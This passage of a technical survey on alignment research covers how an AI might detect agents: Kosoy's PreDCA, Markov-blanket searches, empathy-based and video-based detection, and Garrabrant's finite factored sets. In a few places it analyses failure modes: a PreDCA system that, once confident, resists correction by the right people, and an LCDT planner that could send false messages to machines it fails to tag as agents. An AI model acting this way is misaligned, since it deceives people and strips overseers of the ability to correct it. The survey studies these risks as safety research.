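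In any hypothesis of this kind, the simulator is a precursor, because it could have chosen not to run the simulation. PreDCA therefore discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an AI that people had already built. In the remaining hypotheses, it picks out the humans and combines their utility functions.

The AI would classify the precursors using their goal-directedness scores, the computing power available to them, a rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and whatever people know about other AI systems. Kosoy acknowledges having no concrete plan for this classifier, which requires knowledge from outside computer science. It would also have to handle borderline cases correctly, such as companies, which are not humans, animals or AIs. If the classifier mistook the company that funded the AI for something alien, the AI would discard the true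 hypothesis about where it came from. Kosoy's sketch has a category of irrelevant precursors for non-human agents in the AI's real history, and companies would presumably have to go in that category.

PreDCA still requires someone to specify what a human is. Its definition of an agent narrows down the candidates, but a separate model of humans is needed to pick out the humans among them.

### The nearest precursor

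An AI that served every human precursor, meaning every human who could have prevented it, would serve a large part of humanity, including many dead people. Kosoy refines the proposal by having the AI look for its user, roughly the precursor with the fastest two-way connection to the AI.

The AI tests whether one agent affects another by imagining the first agent acting at random at some moment and calculating how much information the second agent's later observations would contain about those actions. It can then work out how soon after its own start each precursor could have noticed something the AI did and affected the AI in return. The times below are illustrative.

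| Agent | Could it have prevented the AI? | Time for a response to reach the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the terminal | yes, by not starting it | seconds |
| That person's mother | yes, by not having a child | hours, by telephone |
| The company's board | yes, by refusing the money | weeks |
| A long-dead ancestor | yes, by not having children | never |

The person at the terminal comes first. PreDCA excludes evolution's distant past and the ancestors because the AI can't affect them.

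However, the agent with the fastest connection to the AI may not be the one with authority over it. A cat in the room might react to the screen sooner than a slow typist, and a monitoring program would be faster than both. In the 2023 version, the AI starts up in a room with its user, who can read everything the AI writes while the AI watches through a camera. Kosoy warns that the designers would have to set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure that no other agent is in the room. She compares the danger to *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist steps into his machine without noticing the insect inside.

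This version also changes how the AI handles simulations. The AI discards any hypothesis with no user or with several, and it has no separate list of suspicious precursors. Protection against simulators now depends on a conjecture that two physicalist agents who share most of their evidence and start with similar beliefs will end up with similar beliefs. A simulation good enough to fool the AI would have to include the AI's user, so the user should find the simulation about as plausible as the AI does. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it is unclear whether people are the type of agent it covers.

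### Objections

A common objection is that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that anyone who asks whether an AI is good for people is already assuming that people have reasonably well-defined values. She compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which is a useful concept even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a fair defence of using a utility function as an approximation, but it doesn't show that the goal with the highest weight will be one the person would recognise, or that the detector will find a whole person rather than part of one.

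A more specific problem with inferring the goal is that the same policy can be ideal for two substantially different utility functions. Kosoy had conjectured that two such functions must be nearly equivalent, but commenters found counterexamples, and she agreed that the conjecture as stated was false. If one changes a utility function's values for what happens after an action that the agent never takes, the same policy can still be ideal. For example, if someone never opens the cellar door, their behaviour may not reveal whether they would find the cellar dull or unbearable. These gaps matter because a more capable AI acting on someone's behalf is likely to reach situations that the person never did. Kosoy thinks that other versions of the conjecture may be true.

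Another objection is that the theory restricts what a physicalist agent can value. Because the theory can never rule out that a program is running, Kosoy and Appel had to assume that running more programs never makes things worse. A selfish physicalist agent would therefore have to regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and welcome every extra copy of itself. But people can easily imagine lives and worlds they would consider worse than nothing. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory. She has since added a note to the 2023 agenda saying that there now seems to be a satisfactory solution, and an article on a version of the theory without the assumption appeared in April 2025.

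Kosoy also worries that PreDCA would be hard to correct. Once the AI is confident that it has found the right people and worked out what they want, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If it has identified the wrong people, the right ones may have no way to tell it.

### Testing the definition

*Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent* set out to examine Kosoy's measure of agency in order to simplify PreDCA and find holes in it. Kosoy welcomed the project but thought its scope was extremely ambitious and that real-world demonstrations would take many people many years. The proposers replied that they planned to use only a toy setting.

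She advised them to start with the simpler case where a clear boundary separates the agent from its surroundings, and to look for two theorems. The first would show that an observer can infer the long-run goals of a program with a high enough score almost unambiguously. Without this theorem, an AI might find the right person and still pursue the wrong goal. The second would show that another agent with better information, acting on those inferred goals, can eventually achieve them better than the first agent could by itself.

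Kosoy was fairly confident that the definition of goal-directedness was close to correct. She was much less confident in the formula for inferring utility functions, which was her best guess after brief thought. She also advised against building practical systems that could compete with neural networks until the theory was much further along, because of the risks.

The protocol has changed its name twice, to physicalist superimitation and then computational superimitation. In 2023 Kosoy described it as an informal model, to be followed by a rigorous toy model and then by more realistic ones. Her plan puts the underlying theory of agents first, and the work since then has followed that order. Kosoy's recent posts cover topics like learning from ambiguous predictions and guarantees on how quickly a system can learn, and a paper on sequence prediction appeared in April 2026. These results could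 eventually help make an agent detector computable, but they don't yet provide one that a robot could run on its own world model.

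## Finding agents in unlabelled data

The scoring methods start with a candidate agent, such as a triangle on a grid or a mouse on a path, but a robot's sensors deliver only a stream of numbers. Some describe a doorman, some the door, and some the light from the window. Before the robot can compare possible goals for the doorman, it has to work out which numbers describe him.

Suppose a building's control system records 500 unlabelled readings a second. Column 212 could be the position of a person's hand or the opening of a boiler valve. A label like "hand of person 3" would imply that there is a person 3 and that the column belongs to them. Without labels, a search has to find both the agents and their parts.

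### Markov blankets

One approach is to look for boundaries first and goals later. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. It divides the variables into four groups, which a thermostat in a room can illustrate.

| Group | Role | In the thermostat example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | carries influence inwards | the thermometer reading |
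| Active | carries influence outwards | the heater switch |
| Internal | lies behind the boundary | a memory cell that stores the last reading |
| External | everything else | the room, the window, the weather |

The sensory and active variables together form the blanket. The condition they have to meet is:

P(internal, external | blanket) = P(internal | blanket) × P(external | blanket)

Suppose the window is open half the time. The thermometer reads "cold" with probability 0.8 when the window is open and 0.2 when it is closed, and the memory cell stores the reading correctly 90% of the time. Someone who sees only that the cell has stored "cold" can infer a probability of 0.74 that the window is open. Someone who has seen the thermometer read "cold" can infer a probability of 0.8, and looking at the cell as well doesn't change it, because the cell contains no information about the window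 beyond what the thermometer supplies.

In real systems, some information bypasses the boundary. Suppose a draught from the open window also reaches the memory cell, and raises its chance of storing "cold" from 0.9 to 0.95 after a cold reading and from 0.1 to 0.2 after a warm one. Once the thermometer reading is known, the cell and the window still share about 0.007 bits of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A search that allows up to 0.01 bits to bypass the boundary would accept this one, and a search that allows only 0.001 would reject it.

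The thermostat and the room also affect each other over time. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, point out that in such systems the condition applies to the whole history of the blanket. It generally fails for a snapshot of the system in its steady state, so a search that uses only snapshots can miss a real boundary.

### Clustering variables and testing the clusters

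In 2025, Gunnar Zarncke wrote a program that searches for agents in this way, and called the approach unsupervised agent discovery. It has five steps:

1. Filter out variables that show too little activity.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters, grouping variables that have high mutual information.
3. Test whether each cluster meets the blanket condition, allowing a leak of up to ε bits.
4. If the tests fail, reduce N and return to step 2.
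5. Classify the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and count everything else as external.

Zarncke tried the program on a simulation in which several simple controllers share an environment. The data included all of the controllers' variables.

Controllers that interacted or shared resources quickly merged into a single agent, because the condition requires independence and two agents that affect each other are not independent. Step 4 makes the problem worse, because the program responds to every failed test by forming fewer, larger clusters. Raising ε would allow leakier boundaries, but it would also accept clusters that are not separate from their surroundings.

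Merging is a serious problem for a planner because the agents it most needs to identify are often the ones it is interacting with. When a robot asks a person to open a door, the request and the response link their variables. If the search puts the robot and the person in one cluster, the person has no separate tag, and LCDT does not protect them.

Controllers that behaved identically also counted as one agent. Zarncke's example is a set of solar panels in different places that respond to sunlight in the same way. They form one cluster, and the blanket test confirms this. That may be right for a theory like Kosoy's, which counts programs instead of copies, but it is wrong for a planner deciding whether to shade one panel, because only that panel will respond. Shading one panel would also show that the panels are separate, but the method uses only observations, not interventions.

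The third failure is that the program tended to put variables that rarely change in the wrong group. Zarncke altered the simulated controllers so that their states changed more often, but a robot could not do this to the people around it. A guard at a fire exit may do nothing for months, and the variables that represent the guard's readiness to act would look much like those for the wall. Zarncke suggests that a practical version of the program should flag such variables instead of classifying them.

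Even a perfect blanket test would need the right data. A robot can't record what happens inside a person's head, so it would have few internal variables to test. Zarncke notes that developers may at least have access to the internals of powerful AI systems. An unrecorded common cause can also distort the clusters. If a fire alarm sends everyone to the exits but the data contain no variable for the alarm, people who have never met will appear to be connected.

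Finding a boundary doesn't show that it encloses an agent. Zarncke proposes further tests for agency, which the program doesn't yet include. One checks for memory by measuring how much an internal variable's value *k* steps ago reveals about the cluster's next internal state once its other current variables are known. A variable can pass this test just because it changes slowly. Another test would infer a goal from the relationship between the cluster's inputs and outputs. This again requires scoring how well goals predict behaviour, so the result also depends on which goals the observer considers plausible.

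### Boundaries that move

If each variable represents one place in a room, a fixed set of variables can't mark the boundary of a person walking through it, because the person occupies different places at different times. Partly for this reason, Biehl argues in the doctoral thesis *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents* that fixed sets of variables are too restrictive for defining agents. Biehl instead looks for patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable, but applies the idea only to very simple systems of two variables.

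Beck and Ramstead developed an algorithm that lets the boundary move. At each moment, it labels each observed element as part of an object's interior, its boundary or the environment. An element can't go from the interior to the environment without first becoming part of the boundary. The algorithm assumes that a few hidden variables summarise each of these regions, and that the interior and the environment affect each other only through the boundary. It alternates between estimating the labels given the hidden variables and re-estimating the hidden variables and their laws of motion given the labels.

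Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each of four simulated systems and kept the solution with the best score. The score rewards fitting the data with simple dynamics.

- In Newton's cradle, five hanging balls pass momentum back and forth. The most common solution labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that existed only briefly during collisions. Another common solution made the still balls the boundary, so that a ball swinging on one side was the object and a ball swinging on the other was the environment.
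- On a burning fuse, the algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object, and tracked it along the fuse until it went out. Some runs chose the burnt part of the fuse instead, but these solutions scored worse.
- In the Lorenz attractor, a point moves chaotically around two centres. The algorithm labelled the point as "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other, and "boundary" in between.
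- In a simulation of particles that assemble into something like a cell, the algorithm could use up to 11 objects and used five. They included a loose nucleus, a tight nucleus, a simple membrane and a more complex membrane.

The results show that an algorithm can find sensible moving boundaries in unlabelled data. But the algorithm gave the same membrane a new object label when its shape changed. A robot that tagged agents this way might treat a person as a different object when they stood up.

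In its current form, the algorithm is also a poor basis for planning. Beck and Ramstead explain that it approximates the dynamics as linear and treats the remaining effects as noise, so it can divide a system sensibly but can't reliably predict what the system will do.

### Boundaries around things that are not agents

None of the objects in these tests is an obvious agent. More generally, having a Markov blanket doesn't show whether a variable is a decision, because every variable in a causal graph has one. The blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In the door graph, the blanket of the person's choice H consists of the robot's action R and the door D. The robot's utility U is not a decision, but it also has a blanket, which consists of D alone.

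Beck and Ramstead accept that the definition on its own is "too expansive to be of practical use". The number of possible blankets grows explosively with the number of components, and letting the blankets move adds many more. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a principle of parsimony, preferring the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. Their example of a good label is "proton", because knowing that something is a proton helps predict what it will do. This is a good reason to treat protons as things, but it also shows that parsimony doesn't select for agents, since hardly anyone would call a proton an agent.

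*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) applies the same method to product design and treats the surface of a cup as a Markov blanket. The coffee inside and the hand outside affect each other only through the wall, rim and handle. Possati objects that the algorithm finds whichever boundary the data best support, with no guidance about what the boundary should mean or do, and proposes penalising boundaries that don't meet a designer's requirements. When the data are weak, those requirements largely determine the result.

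Someone searching for agents could also add requirements, for example that the thing inside the boundary must pursue a goal. This might exclude the cups, but the requirement would then define what counts as an agent, so the search would no longer be free of assumptions about agents.

The blanket condition also doesn't determine which side of the boundary the agent is on. The thermostat receives the thermometer reading and controls the heater switch, but the room can also be described as receiving heat through the switch and controlling the thermometer. Beck and Ramstead note that their equations are symmetric in this way, so the history of the blanket describes the environment's "policy" as well as the object's. This is why one solution for Newton's cradle could have one swinging ball as the object and the other as the environment.

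In lecture slides called *First-principles definitions of agents* (Baltieri, 2023), the researcher Manuel Baltieri asks whether the blanket approach would count quantum systems as agents. The slides also cover an alternative called informational individuality, which doesn't assume a physical boundary. It measures how well the present state of a system and its environment predicts the system's next state, and splits the result into two parts:

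I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)

Here S is the system now, S′ is the system at the next step and E is the environment now. The first part is the information the system's current state gives about its next state, and the second is the information the environment adds. A group and its members can all score well, so this approach allows individuals at several levels. But Baltieri points out that it has no clear rule for proposing divisions into system and environment, and doesn't account for action. A pendulum in a sealed case would presumably score well, because its position and speed predict its next swing.

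### Using one agent to recognise another

A search could instead start with an example of an agent, such as the AI system itself. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) proposes that the system look for parts of the world that it can predict by using a modified version of its own decision-making. The proposal is inspired by the theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place.

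In one method, an ordinary learning agent first learns one task. It has an encoder that turns an image into a description of the world's state, a transition model that predicts the result of each action, and a network that estimates each action's value. The observing system starts with a copy of these networks. It then watches a different agent perform a different task, without being given that agent's actions or rewards.

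At each step, the system encodes the current image as a state *s*, estimates the value of each possible action, and turns these values into probabilities P(*a*). Its prediction for the next state *s′* is an average over the possible actions:

p\*(*s′* | *s*) = Σ P(*a*) q(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

The sum runs over the actions, and q is the transition model. Training adjusts the networks to minimise this loss:

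L = KL[ p(*s′* | *o′*) ‖ p\*(*s′* | *s*) ] + 10 H(P) + 100 R₁ + 1,000 R₂ + 1,000 R₃

The first term measures how far the prediction is from the state that the encoder computes from the next image, *o′*. The second is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when the system spreads probability over many actions, so minimising it favours a single action. The last three terms penalise the encoder, the transition model and the value network according to how far their weights have moved from those of the original agent. The system therefore looks for an explanation in which something similar to the original agent is acting, though perhaps with different aims.

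Kuhn and colleagues tested this on a 15-by-15 grid. The original agent had learned a food game, earning 1 for each of three pieces of food it collected and losing 0.01 per step. The system then watched an agent trained on an edge game, which earned 1 for reaching the lower-left edge and also lost 0.01 per step. A decoy moved around the grid at random. The researchers then had the system play the edge game to test what it had learned. After 35 episodes, its average score over five runs was far better than a random walk's and approached that of the agent it had watched.

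Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the system had implicitly solved the problem of detecting the agent. This is a reasonable inference, since imitating the decoy would have brought little reward. But they measured only the reward for imitation and did not directly test whether the system could identify which of the two moving things was the agent. They also compared the system only with the random walk and the watched agent. Comparing it with a version that started with random weights would have shown how much the example of an agent helped.

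The experiment can't show whether the system over-attributes agency either. The method assumes that there is an agent to find, and this test had exactly one. The decoy was also easy to rule out if it moved at random, because no policy predicts random movement well. A ball rolling down a slope towards the lower-left edge would be much harder to rule out, since it could follow the same path as the real agent. The system might learn to imitate the ball, and an observer who judged it by reward would count this as a success.

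Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method with several real agents, partial views of the environment, or agents whose policies change. They also chose the original agent by hand, and it had the same structure as the agent it was meant to help find. A robot that used itself as the example would need to recognise people and animals, whose decision-making is probably very different from its own. The method might miss the agents that least resemble the robot.

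### Inferring hidden actions from video

Another way to tell agents from objects is to assume that agents choose actions, and to work out what those actions were. Muppidi (2025), in the Harvard undergraduate thesis *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference*, trains a model to do this from raw images. The model uses slot attention, a technique that divides an image into a fixed number of "slots", each describing part of the scene. For each slot, the model compares two successive frames and infers a hidden action that could have caused the change. Training maximises the following quantity, along with the accuracy of the predicted images:

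Lᵢ = E[ log p(*s*ᵢ′ | *a*ᵢ, *s*) ] − KL[ q(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ′) ‖ p(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) ]

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ′ are the contents of slot *i* in the two frames, *s* is the contents of all the slots in the first frame, and *a*ᵢ is the inferred action. The first term is higher when the action helps predict the next frame. The second penalises actions that are unusual for the slot's policy. A slot containing an agent should develop a structured policy, unlike one containing a wall.

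The thesis compares the model with SAVi, a similar model that tracks objects without inferring actions, on three simple games. Results are averaged over 15 random seeds. In Minigrid, one agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a green box, and the test replaces the box with a red key. In Overcooked, two agents cook together, and the test flips the kitchen upside down. In the particle game, two agents spread out to cover landmarks, and the test adds a third. The table shows how often a simple classifier could identify an agent's action or goal from the best slot. Where there were two agents, the figures are averages.

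| Game and task | Chance | SAVi, familiar | SAVi, new | Muppidi's model, familiar | Muppidi's model, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, action | 25% | 80% | 46% | 93% | 79% |
| Minigrid, goal | 25% | 82% | 51% | 95% | 83% |
| Overcooked, action | 20% | 68.5% | 49% | 80.5% | 71% |
| Particle game, action | 20% | 65% | 48% | 82% | 76% |
| Particle game, goal | 33% | 74.5% | 58% | 86.5% | 84% |

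The new model did better throughout, by a larger margin in unfamiliar conditions. In another test, it had been shown a ball jumping over an obstacle to reach a goal. When the obstacle was gone, it predicted that the ball would go straight to the goal, so it had not simply memorised the jump.

These scores show that the slots contain useful information about agents, but not that the model can identify agents. The classifiers learned from the true actions and goals, and the evaluation ranked the slots by accuracy. In Minigrid, one slot contained the agent and another contained the goal object, a box, but nothing in the model labelled which was which. In all three games, only the agents travel around on their own, so a model could do well by tracking whatever moves. An automatic door or a bouncing ball would have been a useful control.

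The model that Muppidi built also differs from the formula. In the formula, the policy p(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) depends on the slot's state, so it could represent a rule such as "turn left at a wall". In the model, the policy is a fixed set of action probabilities that doesn't depend on the state, so it can represent that something often turns left, but not when. This weakens the claim that structured policies are what separate agents from objects here, although other parts of the model may have learned how actions depend on circumstances.

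Some slots also had boundary errors. In the particle game, each agent, including the new one, got its own slot. But in Overcooked, one slot contained the red agent and the onions it often carried, and another contained the blue agent, the cooking pot and the pot's progress bar. Muppidi sees this as a meaningful grouping of things that work together. It would be a mistake for a planner that must not act through agents, because the planner couldn't plan to move the pot.

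Some features in the particle game's slots had similar values when different agents made the same move. One of the 128 numbers in each slot averaged about −2.5 for each of the three agents when it moved right. A feature like this could help a planner recognise the same action in different agents. But the test didn't measure the feature's value when something pushed an agent to the right.

### Agents spread over many machines

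Each slot covers a visible part of a scene, but many important agents don't appear as one. Zarncke doubts that slot-based methods would find a large language model, which may run on several computers at once and depend on human operators to keep working. A camera in the data centre would show racks of machines, but no part of the image would correspond to the model.

Blankets are more flexible in principle, because Beck and Ramstead's definition allows a boundary in several disconnected pieces. But it is hard to choose among the candidate boundaries. One computer has inputs and outputs, but so do the group of computers running the model, the whole data centre, and the company with its staff. The computers in the group constantly exchange data, which is a reason to merge them. But the model also exchanges messages with its users, so a search that merges whatever interacts might include the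 users too. Several copies of the model could also be merged because they do the same thing or because they work together, both of which caused trouble in Zarncke's simulation.

*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, proposes choosing the level of description before looking for agents' boundaries. The chosen level would be the one at which causes determine their effects most precisely. The draft measures this by assuming that every present state is equally likely and calculating how much the present state reveals about the next.

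Suppose a job is on one of four computers. The first three pass it among themselves at random, so it is equally likely to be on any of them at the next step, and the fourth always keeps it. Knowing which computer currently has the job provides 0.81 bits of information about which will have it next. If we treat the first three computers as one unit and the fourth as another, knowing which unit has the job provides a full bit, because the job never leaves its unit. Grouping the computers this way therefore gives the better description, and the draft's method would look for blankets at that level.

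This gives a reason to treat several machines as one system, but the three computers in the example only pass a job from one to another. The draft argues that for systems shaped by selection, the best level of description will also show where the boundaries of agents are. It reports no experiments, and it is unclear how far the argument applies to a language model that shares its hardware with other software.

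The choice of level affects what a planner can do. Suppose eight computers run a language model that approves requests to open a door. If the planner's world model tags only one of the computers as an agent, LCDT still lets the planner send a false message to the other seven.

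## Inferring causal structure with finite factored sets

A planner can only tag variables that its world model contains. A causal graph can't determine whether a person should appear as one choice or as many small parts, because somebody picks the variables before drawing the arrows.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed finite factored sets partly to avoid this starting assumption. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had shown how to infer causal order from statistics, sometimes without experiments. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) points out that Pearl's method needs a list of variables as well as the statistics. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason correctly about the wrong variables.

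Garrabrant instead starts with a finite set of possible worlds and their probabilities, and treats every question about those worlds as a variable. Many of these variables determine each other's values. Finite factored sets can handle this, unlike Pearl's method for inferring order from observations.

### Worlds, questions and factors

Suppose a robot records each day whether it asked a person to open the door and whether the person turned the handle. There are four possible worlds.

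| World | X: did the robot ask? | Y: did the person turn the handle? | Z: do the answers to X and Y differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | no | no | no |
| 01 | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | no | yes |
| 11 | yes | yes | no |

A partition divides the worlds into groups so that each world is in exactly one group. It amounts to a question with one answer in each world. X, Y and Z are all partitions, and X and Y have no special status just because the robot recorded them.

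A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that, treating each partition as a question, choosing one answer to every question always leaves exactly one world. X and Y form a factorization. For example, "asked" and "did not turn the handle" leave only world 10. X and Z form another, where "asked" and "the answers differ" leave only world 10. Y and Z form a third, and the single question "which of the four worlds is this?" forms a fourth by itself. A finite factored set is a finite set of worlds and one factorization of it, and the partitions in that factorization are its factors.

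The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values fix the variable's value. If the factors are X and Z, the history of X is {X} and the history of Z is {Z}. The history of Y is {X, Z}, because working out whether the person turned the handle requires both factors. Garrabrant defines two relations in terms of histories:

- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
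- X is before Y if the history of Y contains the whole history of X. It is strictly before Y if the history of Y also contains something else.

The talk *Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) illustrates histories with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the starting states of the cells. A cell's history after one step is a block of nine starting cells, and after two steps it is a block of 25 that contains those nine. So the cell's state after one step is before its state after two. Two cells far enough apart are orthogonal because their blocks don't overlap.

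### Why independence reveals shared factors

By the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of each other.

If two variables depend on separate factors, and the factors are independent, it follows easily that the variables are independent too. Proving the converse requires showing that variables with a factor in common are dependent for at least some probability distributions.

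The door example shows why. Let X and Z be the factors, let *p* be the probability that X is 1 (the robot asks), and let *q* be the probability that Z is 1 (the answers differ). The person turns the handle if the robot asks and the answers match, or if the robot doesn't ask and they differ. So P(Y = 1) = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. If X and Y were independent, the following difference would be zero:

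P(X = 1, Y = 1) − P(X = 1) P(Y = 1) = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*q*)

It is zero only if X never varies or *q* is ½. Otherwise, X and Y are dependent, as the theorem requires for variables that share a factor.

Garrabrant's general proof also uses polynomials. The probability of any event is a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values, so independence is an equation between polynomials. If the equation holds for every choice of probabilities, the two sides are the same polynomial. Polynomials, like whole numbers, break down into irreducible pieces in only one way, and here each piece corresponds to a group of factors. By comparing the pieces on the two sides, Garrabrant shows that no factor is relevant to both variables.

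The theorem also covers independence given further information, but this requires a more careful definition of history. Suppose two coins land independently, and someone learns that they match. Seeing one coin would now tell them how the other landed, so the history of either coin, given this information, includes both.

### Inferring the order of the request and the response

Suppose that X is 1 with probability 0.8, Z is 1 with probability 0.1 independently of X, and Y is the exclusive-or of X and Z, meaning that Y is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The robot doesn't know this. It has only its records, which show these frequencies:

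| | Y = 0 (handle not turned) | Y = 1 (handle turned) |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 (did not ask) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| X = 1 (asked) | 0.08 | 0.72 |

X and Y are correlated, since the person turns the handle on 90% of the days when the robot asks and on 10% of the others. A causal graph with only these two variables can't show which comes first. An arrow from X to Y fits the table. So does an arrow from Y to X, if Y is 1 with probability 0.74 and X is 1 with probability 0.973 when Y is 1 and 0.308 when Y is 0. A hidden common cause would fit too.

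Garrabrant also looks at Z, which the robot can calculate from its records. Z is 1 with probability 0.1 whether the robot doesn't ask (0.02/0.20) or does (0.08/0.80), so X and Z are independent. Y and Z are dependent, because Z is 1 with probability 0.02/0.74 ≈ 0.03 when the person turns the handle and 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31 when they don't.

If the independence of X and Z reflects orthogonality, the order follows:

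1. The histories of X and Z have no factor in common.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or Z. None is in the history of Z, so they are all in the history of Y.
3. X and Y together determine Z, so by the same reasoning the history of Y contains the whole history of Z.
4. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor. This factor is in the history of Y but not in the history of X.

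X is therefore strictly before Y. This holds for every factored set that fits the orthogonality facts, including those in which X and Z aren't the factors and those with details the robot can't observe.

A causal graph can also give this order if a researcher adds Z as a third variable, because X → Y ← Z fits all the independence facts in this example. But a researcher following the usual procedure would include Z only if it was already on the list of variables.

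Garrabrant extends the method to a chain of three variables. Let D be whether the door ends up open. Suppose D is related to both X and Z, but once the robot knows Y, neither X nor Z gives any further information about D. Suppose also that Y doesn't determine D, because the door sometimes sticks. Together with the independence of X and Z, these assumptions imply that the request is before the turn of the handle, which is before the state of the door.

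### Ruling out coincidences

The theorem is about independence under every choice of probabilities, but the robot's records come from only one such choice. Inferring structure from them therefore requires assuming that any independence in the data results from the structure of the situation, not from probabilities that happen to balance. One commenter on Garrabrant's talk described this as assuming that the probabilities are in "generic position".

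The assumption rules out the graph with an arrow from Y to X. That graph makes X and Z independent only because 0.74, 0.973 and 0.308 balance exactly. If the probability of Y rose from 0.74 to 0.75 and the other two stayed the same, Z would be 1 on 9.5% of the days when the robot asks and 10.5% of the days when it doesn't. In the structure that produced the data, changing how often the robot asks has no effect on Z.

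*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses two fair coins to illustrate a coincidental independence. The first coin is independent of whether the two match, even though whether they match depends on both coins. This independence disappears if the second coin is slightly biased. (The paper biases the first coin instead, but that would leave the independence intact.) The paper also proves that an independence is structural if it holds throughout some range in which all the factors' probabilities can vary.

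A robot that has only watched one person under one set of conditions can't check this. It would also need more than 20,000 days of records to reliably distinguish 9.5% from 10.5%.

The example also depends on the person doing the unexpected thing equally often whether or not the robot asks, and most people probably don't behave so symmetrically. Suppose instead that the person turns the handle on 90% of the days when the robot asks and 20% of the days when it doesn't. Z is then 1 with probability 0.1 if the robot asks and 0.2 if it doesn't, so Z isn't independent of X and the argument doesn't apply.

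When all four worlds are equally likely, any two of X, Y and Z are independent, so the argument would show both that X is strictly before Y and that Y is strictly before X. No factored set can represent all these independences as orthogonality. Garrabrant calls this a major obstacle to using the framework to reason about logical statements, where he expects such distributions to be common.

### Describing a person at several levels

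The framework's most useful feature for tagging agents may be that one model can include both a person's choice and the parts of the body that carry it out. Let N be a complete list of the nerve signals in the person's arm, and suppose N determines Y, whether the person turns the handle. The state of the door, D, depends on Y and on whether the door sticks.

Given Y, the nerve signals provide no further information about the door. Given N, Y provides no further information about the door either, because N determines Y. Under the rules for reading independence from a causal graph, these two facts would imply that the door is independent of both Y and N. This is false, so no causal graph of these variables can show exactly the right independences. Garrabrant and colleagues make this argument using the average of a list of numbers. A factored set avoids the problem because the history of any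 variable that N determines is contained in the history of N.

This could help with the commenter's worry about LCDT, that a planner might avoid influencing "an agent" but still influence "a biological neural net". A planner with both descriptions in one model could infer that N determines Y, and that any plan to change the nerve signals is a plan to change the choice. This may be why the framework is attractive for restating LCDT, as Shimi and Hubinger suggested.

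However, extending a tag from the choice to everything that shares a factor with it would tag far too much. The robot's request is in the history of Y, so the robot would tag its own action as part of the person. The designers would still need a rule for where the person ends.

Garrabrant also hopes to infer which concepts are natural. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Someone could instead describe it with the odd concepts "grue" (green and 0, or blue and 1) and "bleen" (blue and 0, or green and 1). If number and colour are independent, both are strictly before the grue–bleen distinction, which gives a formal reason to regard them as more basic.

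In the door example, this method picks out X and Z as basic and Y as derived. But most people would call Y the person's decision, while Z is whether the person did the unexpected thing. Looking for the most basic variables is therefore not a way to find decisions.

### Agency as the future acting on the past

In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant describes an agent as "a mechanism through which the future is able to affect the past". An agent chooses among possible actions by predicting their consequences, so in a sense the consequence causes the action, even though the action comes first in physical time. The action also causes the consequence, which makes a loop that causal graphs don't allow.

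Garrabrant solves this by separating the consequences from the agent's model of them, which is a simplified version. The model comes first, then the action, then the full consequences. Causal graphs represent this order badly because they would normally have an arrow from the detailed version to the simplified version computed from it. That arrow points the wrong way for an agent that acts on the simplified version.

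In a factored set, a simplified version of a variable can come earlier than the variable itself. Suppose three independent factors matter when a person opens a door: which way the door opens, whether the person is in a hurry, and whether the door sticks. A person in a hurry always pushes, while anyone else notices which way the door opens and pushes or pulls accordingly.

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
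| The person's model: does the door open by pulling? | {how it is hung} |
| The action: pull or push | {how it is hung, hurry} |
| The full outcome, including how the door is hung and whether it opened | {how it is hung, hurry, sticking} |

The outcome's history contains the action's history, which contains the model's, so the model comes first, then the action, then the outcome. The model is also part of the full outcome, so in a sense the outcome affects the action without creating a loop.

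The episode notes for *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), from the AI safety podcast *AXRP*, illustrate the framework's aim with a chess player whose move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, which in turn depends on the move. The framework is meant to represent such dependencies without building in the ideas of belief or agency.

But because the framework leaves out belief and agency, it doesn't identify them. Suppose a spring replaces the person. How far the spring pulls depends on how the door is hung and on the temperature, and the outcome depends on the pull and on whether the door sticks. The histories are nested in the same way, although the spring predicts nothing. The table also assumes the person is right about the door. If they wrongly think it opens by pulling, their model isn't a simplified version of what happens to the door, even though they are acting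 as an agent.

### What the order leaves open

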